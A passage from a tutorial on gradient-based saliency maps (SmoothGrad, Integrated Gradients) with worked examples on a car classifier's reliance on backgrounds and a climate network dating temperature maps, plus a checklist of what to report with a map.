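- *Sparseness:* a contribution method, or a plain gradient if the question is about sensitivity.
- *Smoothness across neighbouring pixels:* averaging the finished map over a window.

### A developer checking for background use

Suppose a developer has trained a classifier on photographs of cars, most of them on highways, and wants to know whether it relies on the highway.

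The developer wants to know how the decision would change if the background were different, and so needs a sensitivity method. A highway may raise the scores for both "car" and "truck" without affecting the choice between them, so the developer should explain the difference between the car score and the runner-up's score. The relevant changes are visible, which favours smoothing. Retraining would not help, because the developer needs to know about this particular network. Sparseness matters little, because the developer will add up the values over whole regions.

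SmoothGrad with noise of 10% of the range is a reasonable choice, with two separate runs of 50 copies for each photograph. The next step is to compare the background with the car. Adding up absolute values would exaggerate the role of the background, because random errors always count as positive and the background usually covers more pixels. Multiplying the two maps pixel by pixel avoids this. If $g$ is the true smoothed derivative and $e_1$ and $e_2$ are the independent errors of the two runs, then

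$$\mathbb{E}\left[(g+e_1)(g+e_2)\right] = g^2$$

The sum of these products over the background estimates its total squared sensitivity without the bias.

The map alone can't show whether the network relies on the background, so the developer should also paste cars from the photographs onto fields and car parks and measure how often the prediction changes. Some cars should be pasted onto other highways as a control, since pasting can itself change the prediction. If predictions change much more often on fields than on highways, the network relies on the background, even if the maps are dark there. If the maps are bright there but the predictions stay the same, the network responds to the background without depending on it for the decision. The maps help most in choosing which part of the background to replace, such as the road surface or the sky.

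### A scientist explaining one forecast

Suppose a climate scientist has a network like the one Bommer and colleagues trained to recognise the decade of a temperature map, and wants to know which regions led it to assign one map to the 2050s.

This is a question about contributions, so the scientist first has to choose an output and a baseline. The network gives a probability $y_i$ for each decade, and Bommer and colleagues convert these into a year by weighting the central year $\bar{Y}_i$ of each decade:

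$$\hat{y} = \sum_i y_i\,\bar{Y}_i$$

Explaining $\hat{y}$ gives contributions in years, which are easier to interpret than contributions to a raw score. With Integrated Gradients, the contributions add up to the predicted year minus the year predicted for the baseline map. If those years are 2055 and 2000, the regions' contributions total 55 years.

The obvious baseline is zero everywhere, meaning that every grid cell has its average temperature. With this baseline, a cell that stays average while the rest of the world warms contributes nothing, even though it may be strong evidence for a late date. For example, if each standard deviation of warming in such a cell lowers the predicted year by 2, the cell contributes $0 \times (-2) = 0$ years. If the baseline is instead a typical map of the 2050s, where the cell is 1.5 standard deviations above average, it contributes $(0 - 1.5) \times (-2)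 = 3$ years. The zero baseline is suited to explaining why the predicted date is so late, and the typical map to explaining why it is later or earlier than for other maps of that decade.

The scientist can start without noise, because smoothing brought no significant gain in robustness on the simpler of the two climate networks and Integrated Gradients already averages many gradients. As a quick check, the scientist can alter the map slightly several times and add up the contributions by region each time. If the ranking of the regions changes while the predicted year does not, the scientist should average Integrated Gradients over noisy copies of the map. To find out how the prediction would respond to slightly warmer water in the North Atlantic, the scientist needs a separate sensitivity map.

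Either way, the result explains the network's forecast, not the climate. Sarpong and Commey warn against assuming that a feature important to a model is also important to the underlying phenomenon. A region may help the network date a map simply because its temperature closely follows global warming, even if the region doesn't influence warming elsewhere.

### What to report with the map

The settings needed to recompute a map are only part of a good report. The ten-item checklist that Sarpong and Commey propose also asks for evidence, including at least one randomization test, one measure of faithfulness and one of stability. For a smoothed map, the most useful additions are:

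- the plain gradient for the same output, processed in the same way
- the question the map is meant to answer, and the size of change it concerns
- a faithfulness test with changes of that size, for both the smoothed map and the plain gradient
- maps at half and twice the noise level
- the baseline, if the map shows contributions
- any averaging over neighbouring pixels, and any other processing before display
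- known weaknesses that could affect this use, such as noisy inputs unlike the training data

Showing the plain gradient beside the smoothed map lets readers see how much the averaging changed. If the two maps agree, the plain gradient would have been enough. If they differ, the network's gradient varies within the range of the noise, and the faithfulness test shows which map better predicts the changes of interest. Scaling each picture to its own maximum hides how much smoothing has shrunk the derivatives, so the report should also give the ratio of the two maps' norms.

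Most of this fits into a caption, such as this one with invented numbers: "This map shows SmoothGrad of the car score minus the truck score, averaged over 100 noisy copies, with noise of 0.1 on a pixel range of 0 to 1 and absolute values taken after averaging. The rank correlation between two seeds was 0.96. The map's length was 0.4 times that of the plain gradient (shown on the left). For random changes of 0.1 per pixel, the typical prediction error was 0.8 for this map and 1.9 for the plain gradient."
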